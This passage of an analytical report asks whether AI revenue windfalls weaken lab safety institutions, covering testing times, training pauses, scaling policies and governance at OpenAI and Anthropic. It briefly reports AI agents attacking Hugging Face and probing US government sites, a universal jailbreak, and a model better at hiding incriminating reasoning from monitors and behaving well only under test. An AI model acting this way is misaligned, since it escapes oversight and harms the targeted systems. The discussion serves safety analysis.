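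Anthropic's actions since the rewrite are partly evidence against the claim. On November 30, 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, its chief executive announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). A company that cared only about sales would be unlikely to do this so soon after going public. Earlier that month, Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. The summary is worth following up but is not solid evidence, and the importance of the activation depends on which part of the policy was involved.

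In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". A manager can choose the same pause that a rule would require, but can also choose to end it, and continuing it will become more expensive as the bills for computing power fall due. A score based only on the text of the policy would miss a voluntary pause, so the pause should be recorded in a separate note on how Anthropic uses its authority.

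### Figures on staff and spending

Resources are the hardest quality to score from outside. In version 2.2, Anthropic expected its stricter security standard to require about 5% to 10% of employees to work on security or closely related work. With roughly 5,300 employees, that would now be 265 to 530 people. But this is an estimate of the staff needed, not a count of actual staff, and much of the work is preventing theft rather than testing whether a model is dangerous.

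Version 3.4 gives no figure for safety staff or spending, but it puts the Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of ensuring that the work gets "sufficient resources". In its reply about Preparedness, OpenAI named the areas of work and the person in charge but did not say how large the teams were.

Even an accurate count of safety staff is hard to interpret without knowing the company's size and the team's workload. If a safety team grows from 50 people to 100 while the company grows from 1,000 to 5,000, its share of staff falls from 5% to 2%. That might still be enough if the number of models stays the same and better tools do more of the testing. A useful disclosure would therefore give, at the start and end of the period, the number of people whose main job is safety, the computing power they used and the number of models they had to check.

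### DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Outside ratings give a broader view of labs whose rules are harder to compare line by line. The best known come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger control of AI. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a panel of independent experts graded nine companies using public material and information the companies supplied. The grades covered six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival), governance, and information sharing.

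MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) report the latest AI Safety Index scores. Fortune (2025) covered the previous edition, and a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, quotes the first edition's results.

| Company | 2024 | December 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ or C | C+ (2.66) |
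| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ or C | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C+ or C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D range, sixth place | Fourth place |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D range, fourth place | F (0.65), seventh place |

Most of these companies have better grades than in 2024. But in 2026 the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta still climbed two places in the same edition. The overall grade covers six areas, so a company can make up for a weaker promise with better testing or fuller reports. OpenAI, for example, came first for risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with outside testers, although the panel reached that view before the reported changes to Preparedness.

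The grades also depend on what companies are willing to tell the panel. Only five of the eight companies answered its survey in 2025, so part of the difference between two companies' grades may come from openness rather than safety. Ranks are even less reliable for measuring change, since a company can rise because another has fallen. The finding about pause commitments is more useful for tracking erosion than any of the overall grades.

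Google and Meta earn most of their income from advertising and were rich long before the AI boom. If their labs loosened the same kind of promise as Anthropic and OpenAI did, the cause looks more likely to be something all four share, such as competition, than a rush of AI revenue. xAI's lower grade is harder to interpret, because it doesn't by itself show which of the company's safety institutions got worse, if any did.

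The reviewers also noticed that the same four companies gradually reversed bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. This could matter a great deal, but it needs a separate entry because it changes what customers may do with a model, not who inside the company can stop a dangerous one.

### Evidence that misleads

Counting teams by name can make safety work look stronger or weaker than it is. In 2023 OpenAI went from one trust and safety division to three teams, but it had also stopped looking for a new head of trust and safety. TechCrunch illustrated the closure of Mission Alignment with a job advertisement for OpenAI's separate "Alignment" team, so a hurried reader could wrongly conclude that the company had ended its research on making models follow human intent.

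Departing staff often know things that outsiders don't, but they are not a random sample, because people who are content have less reason to leave or to talk to a reporter. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns and later spoke at a protest outside its headquarters. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Staff who stayed are also biased, since many hold very valuable shares.

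A lack of complaints from former employees is also weak evidence, because they may have been barred from speaking. Until 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign lifelong agreements not to criticize the company, or lose shares they had already earned. A rise in complaints after that could simply mean that people felt free to speak. Dropping the practice gave departing employees more freedom to criticize the company, and a list of only closed teams would leave out that improvement.

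Company statements can be accurate and still give the wrong impression. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 explained the new policy at length without using the word "pause". Readers had to compare the policies to see what Anthropic had removed. But companies sometimes report their own failings. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. An admission like this deserves more trust than a reassurance because the company had little to gain by inventing it.

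Several news stories may also amount to a single piece of evidence. CTech and the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, both reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness. CTech was relaying the Financial Times, and the database entry, dated two days before OpenAI's denial, presents the closure as fact. Anyone who counted these as separate confirmations would have scored Preparedness as gone, but the evidence supports "disputed" at most.

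## Checking whether testing and planning have been cut short

A lab can keep every safety team and rule it had before a windfall and still leave them too little time to work. Karl's oil governments spent while the money lasted and put off hard choices. Similar haste at an AI lab should leave traces in dates and documents:

- The lab allows fewer days between finishing a model and releasing it.
- It publishes its safety report after customers have started using the model.
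- It loosens its rules when a rival releases something risky.
- It promises so much future income to suppliers that it can't afford to pause.

Testing time is the hardest of these to measure. Labs announce release dates but rarely say when they finished a model, and they may keep training it while testers work on an earlier version.

### Testing times in 2024 and 2025

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. The Financial Times published a similar account in April 2025, after speaking to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days with the newer o3. They also described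 the work as less thorough and short of resources. One tester called the change "reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

All three articles relay the same Financial Times report, which is good evidence that testers thought they had too little time but weaker evidence that revenue was the cause. The newspaper's sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI, which could hurry a lab even if its revenue were flat. Two models are also too few to establish a trend, and GPT-4 may have taken longer partly because OpenAI was still inventing many of its tests.

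In the best-known case of a late safety report, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google had labelled the release experimental, but people were already using the model. The tests may have been done on time, but outsiders couldn't read the results and object before the release. A rush of AI revenue is unlikely to explain the delay, since it would reach Google DeepMind only indirectly.

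### GPT-6 Astra, from first warning to release

An unusually full set of dates is available for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Most come from three OpenAI publications: *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the safety report that a lab publishes with a model.

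| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| From July | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| August 7 | Judged that Astra might have "Critical" hacking abilities, and slowed its release |
| August 18 | Announced the two-week pause and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
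| September 1 | Confirmed the "Critical" rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release |
| September 3 | Published the system card and gave selected organizations access |
| September 9 | Added to the card's account of what its alignment tests could not establish |
| September 22 | Corrected scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly |

"Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

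OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it first suspected the model had reached this level. Those 27 days don't measure how long testing lasted, because some tests came before August 7 and the company may have kept changing the model afterwards. OpenAI published the card on time, and its safety overview describes what the company tested, but not how many days testers had with the version that customers received. The release date is also slightly unclear, since Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT users would get the model "in the coming days".

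Testers need time with the final version of a model because its safeguards can change late. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting round the model's safeguards, in only six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The institute may have lacked access rather than time. To settle such questions, a system card would need to say when testers received the final version and when they reported back.

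### How automated testing shortens the calendar

A shorter testing window doesn't always mean less testing. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for each human workday, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. If testers used agents at the same rate, and an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, the time needed would be

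D = h + (T − h) / (1 + a)

where T is the number of days the team would need without agents, h is the part of that time when only people can do the work, and a is the number of agent-days for each human day.

Suppose a team needs 60 days to test a model by hand. If a is 3.1 and agents can speed up all of the work, the team could finish in about 15 days. But if 12 of the 60 days go on work that agents can't speed up, such as a laboratory trial or an argument over an unclear result, the team needs about 24 days. A lab that allowed 15 days would then be cutting the work short, even though that is more than the few days testers had for o3.

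The real saving is probably smaller. The figure of 3.1 covers all of OpenAI's research, and it counts effort rather than useful results. In more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, a person still stepped in at least once.

Automation also allows tests that would take a team months by hand. For Astra's system card, OpenAI ran a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its own programmers' work. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If checking each task took a person ten minutes, ten people would need about 112 working days to check them all.

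However, a model that recognizes a test may behave well only while the test lasts, and repeating the test thousands of times won't reveal that. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in the card. Monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. Testers may therefore need more time with newer models to reach the same confidence, even if each test runs faster. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly wrote in September that confidence in monitoring would increasingly limit the pace of AI progress.

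### Rules that bend to rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the clause narrower than a general right to match rivals, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

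The clause shortens a lab's planning horizon because it lets a competitor's release date override a test schedule. But it is poor evidence that a sudden rush of revenue weakens safety institutions, because it depends on what rivals do and a lab with falling sales would find it just as tempting.

OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it explained its handling of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August, Anthropic had just said it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. OpenAI slowed down anyway. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development of a model at the "Critical" level while it worked on safeguards. OpenAI's conduct was therefore consistent with its written rule, even though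 a rival was continuing its work. But OpenAI also said that it was rewriting the framework, so a fair comparison will have to check whether the new version still requires a pause and what it allows when a rival is less careful.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general sale in April 2026, when its revenue was growing fastest, because the model was so good at hacking. It gave the model only to selected organizations, then put a safer version on general sale in June. Anthropic's Dianne Penn described the June release as "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

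The cost of waiting two months depends on how much more Anthropic would have sold. Its revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second, so the restriction didn't stop its growth. If a general release would have added another 10% to second-quarter revenue, Anthropic gave up about $1.2 billion in sales, slightly more than its operating profit for the quarter. It may have given up much less, because a company short of computing power can't serve every customer who wants a new model, and some Mythos users would have taken capacity from users of older models.

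Anthropic could easily afford a loss of that size, but this doesn't prove that its reserves explain its decision, because its older models were also bringing in plenty of money. The case is evidence against the simple claim that a lab with soaring revenue always releases as soon as it can. It may also have influenced OpenAI, since Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) likens Astra's staged release to that of Mythos.

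The company did not show the same caution in the rest of its schedule. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within about two weeks around the start of June, Anthropic and OpenAI both warned that AI was advancing too fast, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially for a stock market listing.

### OpenAI's training pauses

The pause OpenAI announced in August covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from graded results. It was the company's first pause in any AI development over safety. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Forlini reports an estimate of $4 million to $15 million,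 but this covers only the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI was losing money at the time. It took in $6.7 billion from April to June and made an operating loss of $12.3 billion, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The company had to cover that loss, nearly $1 billion a week, with money from investors or lenders. A lab can therefore pause without a revenue windfall, at least for a couple of weeks.

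The pause also disrupted OpenAI's business less than it might seem. The company kept selling its existing products, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release a new model soon, though he said the delay would affect later releases. The large run that stayed on hold until August 28 was for future versions of Astra, so pausing it didn't delay the September launch.

Some online commenters suspected that OpenAI stopped its training run because it was going badly, and used safety as an excuse. 刘 notes that outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference. OpenAI's detailed account of its new safeguards makes this explanation less likely, but only someone with access to the training results could rule it out.

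OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The incidents dated from the summer, so they don't necessarily mean that the safeguards OpenAI announced in August had failed. This was the second pause within three months, which makes the first look less like a one-off gesture.

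Companies can have reasons besides money to keep such pauses short. Kahn reports that Pachocki, the chief scientist, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common but also sees a strong argument for training much smarter models quickly, because the world will need them for defence. A manager who believes this could hurry a test without considering sales.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

Altman said on September 11, 2026, that OpenAI would not go public that year. "Given everything happening with safety, right now would be an ill-advised moment," he told Fortune, adding that the company felt no pressure to list (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said he was happy to do the safety work "as a private company". *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) also quotes this remark.

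But OpenAI was already leaning towards a 2027 listing in June, and the reasons then were financial. Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. The Decoder reported that advisers pointed to unsettled markets and the poor performance of SpaceX's shares after its listing, and that OpenAI was making heavy losses while ChatGPT's user numbers had stalled. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, counts three successive explanations for much the same date: valuation, readiness and safety. The safety explanation may be sincere, but OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to wait, so the decision is weak evidence that it gave up money for safety.

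By waiting, OpenAI went without the money that a public share sale like Anthropic's might have raised, but it has avoided the pressure of quarterly profit forecasts. It could wait only while private investors were willing to fund its losses, so the decision depended on capital rather than revenue.

### Whether a long pause is still affordable

None of these delays lasted more than about two months, and the labs kept selling older models throughout. A pause of a year or more would be a much harder test, especially for Anthropic, whose bills for computing power from late 2027 are due to far exceed its present revenue. Its reserves could cover the difference for a while. After that, managers would have to release a new model, renegotiate with suppliers or find new investors, regardless of the safety test results.

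## Checking whether control has concentrated

Whether a lab keeps a pause going while its bills fall due depends on who has the final say, and a windfall can change that. Karl claimed that oil money concentrates power in whoever already receives it. Several of the companies in Blanchard's study used their lawsuit money to buy out shareholders who could challenge the managers. To check for something similar at a lab, we can ask four questions about it before and after the money arrived:

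1. Who appoints the directors, who in turn choose the chief executive?
2. Who can remove the people who appoint the directors?
3. Who can change these rules, and how large a majority do they need?
4. Which of these people get richer when the company grows faster?

The third question matters because a trust that appoints most of a board has little power if someone else can abolish the trust.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

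OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors. Donations couldn't pay for its plans, so in 2019 it moved its business into a company that could take investors' money, and left the nonprofit's directors in full control. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft came to own 49% of the company but had no say in choosing the directors.

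On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They told Microsoft only minutes beforehand. Microsoft and other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, pressed the directors to take him back. When a senior manager told the directors that they had no right to let the company die, one replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

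Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. On November 20, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped remove Altman, was among those who signed. Altman was back the next day, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Employees had money at stake. Thrive had been preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and few investors would have paid that for a company whose staff had left. But the employees may also have trusted Altman, or resented a board that barely explained itself. Comparing signing rates between employees with many shares and those with few wouldn't settle why they signed, because about 91% of the staff did, which leaves little variation.

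The episode is also an imperfect test of a safety institution. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had led to the dismissal. Fried and Reiter cite press reports that the directors were also worried about how hastily Altman was selling new products. On either account, the board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive but couldn't make the dismissal last, because it couldn't run the company without its staff, and Microsoft was ready to hire them.

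### The OpenAI Foundation's powers

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors are legally required to balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors.

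The agreement also strengthened the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. According to Stokel-Walker, the internal Safety Advisory Group usually assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone designated in his place decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision, so on paper OpenAI has a stronger check on releases than an ordinary company would.

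The committee's independence is less certain, because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. A director who has just approved a launch at one meeting is unlikely to block it at another. OpenAI has reduced this problem in two cases. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

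Fried is still doubtful. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that Altman selected the current board himself. He also argued that its members are no more constrained than the 2023 members were, although he doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon.

The foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI's growth. Its 26% stake is worth about $325 billion at the November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion. Directors can't keep the money, which is for charitable work, but those who care about that work have a reason to want the shares to rise. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was hard for people in this position not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

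None of this is good evidence that a windfall concentrated control at OpenAI. The 2023 crisis came before the large rise in AI revenue, and OpenAI changed its structure because it needed more money from investors. Fried expects that if investors dislike the structure when OpenAI tries to list its shares, the company may ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement. In that case too, OpenAI would be making a concession because it needed money.

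### How Anthropic designed its trust

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from early on, but its founders thought this allowed directors to consider the public without giving them much reason to. When Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it pointed out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. The trust was meant to be a stockholder with no interest in profit. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company, and it holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect some of the directors.

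The trust was to elect one of the five directors, then two, then three. Each step depended on the passage of time or on how much money Anthropic had raised, and the trust was to have a majority within four years. A rush of capital could therefore strengthen this check sooner, the opposite of what the resource curse would predict. The trust gained the right to elect a majority in February 2026, well over a year before the deadline.

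Anthropic kept some influence over the trustees. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic chose the first trustees. The trustees elected their successors, but had to consult the company's directors and chief executive about each appointment. They could ask the company for information, which it could withhold in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets. If the trustees neglected their duties, the company and some large, long-standing stockholders could take action to enforce the trust, but members of the public could not.

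The trustees have also been slow to use their powers. Jay Kreps, one of the directors they had chosen, left the board in May 2026. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, his seat was still empty on October 7. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could usually break a tie. The trust was entitled to elect a majority of the board but went at least four months without one.

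The trustees' expertise has changed as well. The first five included Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center. By October 2026 the trust had four members: the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the economist Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston, who teaches business ethics, wrote that the trust seemed well equipped to consider foreign policy and economic disruption, but less equipped to consider the danger of losing control of AI. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety.

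### What the founders gained at the listing

Anthropic created a special share for its seven founders just before it went public. The Information reported in August 2026 that the share would give the company's leaders extra votes for the first time (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). Anthropic now has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
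|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few specified matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |

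The general vote covers shareholder resolutions and the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If every holder of Class A stock voted against the founders' candidate, that candidate would still win 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic can't dilute the founders' majority by issuing more shares.

The founders own far less of the company than they control. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, and that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund. These figures imply that Anthropic has about 17 billion shares, of which the founders' combined 1.7 billion are about 10%. The founders could give away nearly all of their ordinary shares and keep their special vote.

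A majority of the founders decides how to cast the Class F vote, and if they can't agree, the vote follows the split among Class A holders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. At present, four founders have to agree to form a majority. If only three were left, two of them could direct more than half of the general vote, so control could become much more concentrated without a rule change.

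The listing took power mainly from outside investors. Before it, common shareholders elected two directors and investors with preferred shares elected a third, whose seat Anthropic had created in 2023 to give them a direct voice. The founders now control all three seats. The trust still elects the other four, though it needs an additional approval for one of them, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

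### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and designed it from the start so that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow as the trust gained seats, but Anthropic didn't publish the thresholds. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, argued that outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders opposed.

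Anthropic's charter is the public document that sets out its share classes. loops examined the version in force just before the listing and found no clause that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was private.

The answer is different after the listing. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust together, but not separately. Outside shareholders, who used to be the threat to the trustees, can no longer win a general vote without the founders' support.

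This matters because the trustees' main power is to choose the people who supervise the founders. Suppose the four directors they elected decided to replace Dario Amodei because he refused to delay a dangerous model. If the override covers that decision, the other founders and the staff could vote to reverse it. The staff might not need to threaten to resign, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023 to get their chief executive back.

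The trust's remaining strength depends on how many employees must agree, and on whether the two groups can abolish the trust or only reverse particular decisions. The 50.1% figure applies to general matters, so it doesn't establish either one. Requiring three-quarters of employees to agree would protect the trustees much better than requiring half.

Ending the trust wouldn't release Anthropic from its public purpose. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus, explains that the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions if the trust's stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. But the public can't sue the directors, so someone else would have to enforce those provisions.

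### Protection from Wall Street or power for seven people

Anthropic argues that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and that their votes shield the company from investors who want quick profits. The link between profit forecasts and injuries at ordinary firms gives this argument some support. Shareholders can't dismiss Amodei for missing a forecast, and he didn't risk losing a shareholder vote when he paused the release of new models soon after the listing.

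*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) offers a second reading alongside the first, in which the arrangement puts decisions about AI safety in the hands of a small group that customers and investors can't replace. The founders have a lot of money at stake, although they have pledged most of it to charity. They also have some influence over the trustees who are meant to check them. Nasdaq rules don't require an independent nominating committee at a company whose board answers to one controlling holder. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on its nominating committee, which gets advance notice when the trustees appoint a new trustee.

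Both readings are partly right. The special votes prevent shareholders from punishing a long pause by removing the founders, but they don't protect Anthropic from its suppliers, who can still demand payment during a pause. Anthropic has promised them hundreds of billions of dollars. Zinner points out that several suppliers own non-voting shares but have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay the rent.

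The founders gained their majority during the year when Anthropic's revenue and capital rose fastest, which fits the idea that windfalls concentrate control. A company that investors are eager to fund can also set its own terms. In September 2026 Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, as The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

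But founders of technology companies often seek extra votes when their companies go public, with or without a windfall. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among all new listings the share was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Anthropic's founders would quite possibly have asked for extra votes even if sales had grown half as fast. The employees' part in overruling the trust is much more unusual, and is better evidence of whether a safety institution has weakened.

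### Fried and Reiter's warning about guardians

Most critics of bodies like Anthropic's trust expect them to do too little. Their members depend on managers for information, the company needs investors' money, and nobody rewards a trustee for stopping a profitable product. Fried and Reiter agree that this could happen, but worry more that the members will do too much.

Fried and Reiter use the term "guardians" for directors or trustees who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Because a goal such as benefiting humanity is vague, no company can write a contract that rewards guardians for achieving it, and no investor can dismiss them for misjudging it. Guardians may therefore take a drastic step that costs investors a lot of money. Investors and managers then fight back, and the guardians lose both their power and whatever they were trying to protect.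 Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the guardians harm both the investors and their own mission.

They know of only three companies where guardians could override investors and the mission clashed sharply with profit. The first to fail was Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the company's social mission and brand. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors, but Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran the business.

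Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board kept their quarrels private for about twenty years. In July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it wouldn't renew the licence of the company that made Ben & Jerry's in Israel, because that company also sold the ice cream in Israeli settlements. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in response. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely. After Unilever split off its ice cream business in 2025, the new owner imposed a nine-year term limit that removed three of the independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign the new owner's code of conduct.

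This case fits the theory well, but it is less damning than Fried and Reiter suggest. The arrangement lasted two decades, and the board claims that in that time it saved a Vermont factory the chief executive wanted to close. Fried and Reiter also argue that the Israeli boycott fell outside the mission the board was meant to protect. If so, the trouble arose because the board exceeded its powers, and clearer limits might have prevented it. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the paper's disputes, so it is worth looking for other accounts.

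OpenAI is their second case. The directors risked wiping out investors, Altman returned, and several researchers who cared most about safety eventually left, some to start rival companies. But we don't know what would have happened if the board had done nothing. The researchers might have left anyway, and if the directors' main complaint was that Altman misled them, keeping quiet would have meant supervising someone they didn't believe. It also matters that the staff defeated the directors, who were completely secure on paper because OpenAI's investors had no right to remove them.

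Anthropic was the success story, at least until the listing. Fried and Reiter argued in May 2026 that it had avoided trouble because a supermajority of investors could get rid of the trust, which they call a "kill switch". Fried told Gioino that trustees who can lose their positions will back down before a conflict goes too far, but he acknowledged that nobody had tested this. The trustees have never publicly opposed the company on anything important, so they may have kept their positions only because they have done too little to provoke anyone.

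Fried and Reiter thought of the kill switch as protection for investors, but the 2026 prospectus changes the argument. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees now control the switch, and the trustees have to avoid provoking the people they are supposed to restrain. That makes a public fight less likely, but it also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

The three cases suggest how a windfall could weaken a trust or a board, though they are too few to prove a general rule, and one of the companies sold ice cream, not AI. As a company's value grows, a guardian's decision can cost everyone else more, which gives them a stronger motive to remove the guardian. A legal right that nobody minded when the company was small may not survive its first use once the company is worth a trillion dollars. Fried and Reiter also doubt that one or two companies with guardians would do society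 much good, since rivals without guardians would take whatever business those companies turned down.

### Whether shares silence the staff

Employees can restrain a lab by refusing to work, leaving or warning the public. But in 2023, OpenAI's staff used their collective power to defeat a board that was trying to restrain the chief executive. A *Harvard Law Review* note that Fried and Reiter cite calls employees with shares "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will care more about profit than about a company's social mission.

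OpenAI also used shares to keep people quiet after they left. Its old agreements barred departing employees from criticizing the company or mentioning that they had promised not to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned over safety, refused to sign, even though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and released most former employees from their promises. Paper wealth can therefore silence people when the company can take it back, though some will speak anyway.

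Staff at Anthropic and other labs have continued to speak out since share values rose sharply, as Jacob Coxon did after leaving Anthropic. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development.

That letter is evidence against the idea that everyone who gets rich stops speaking out, but the signatories gave up much less than they would have by resigning. They asked for a slowdown that would apply to every company, so their own employer wouldn't necessarily fall behind. They were also a minority, since Anthropic alone employs several times as many people. Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, they weren't threatening to leave, so no company had to respond.

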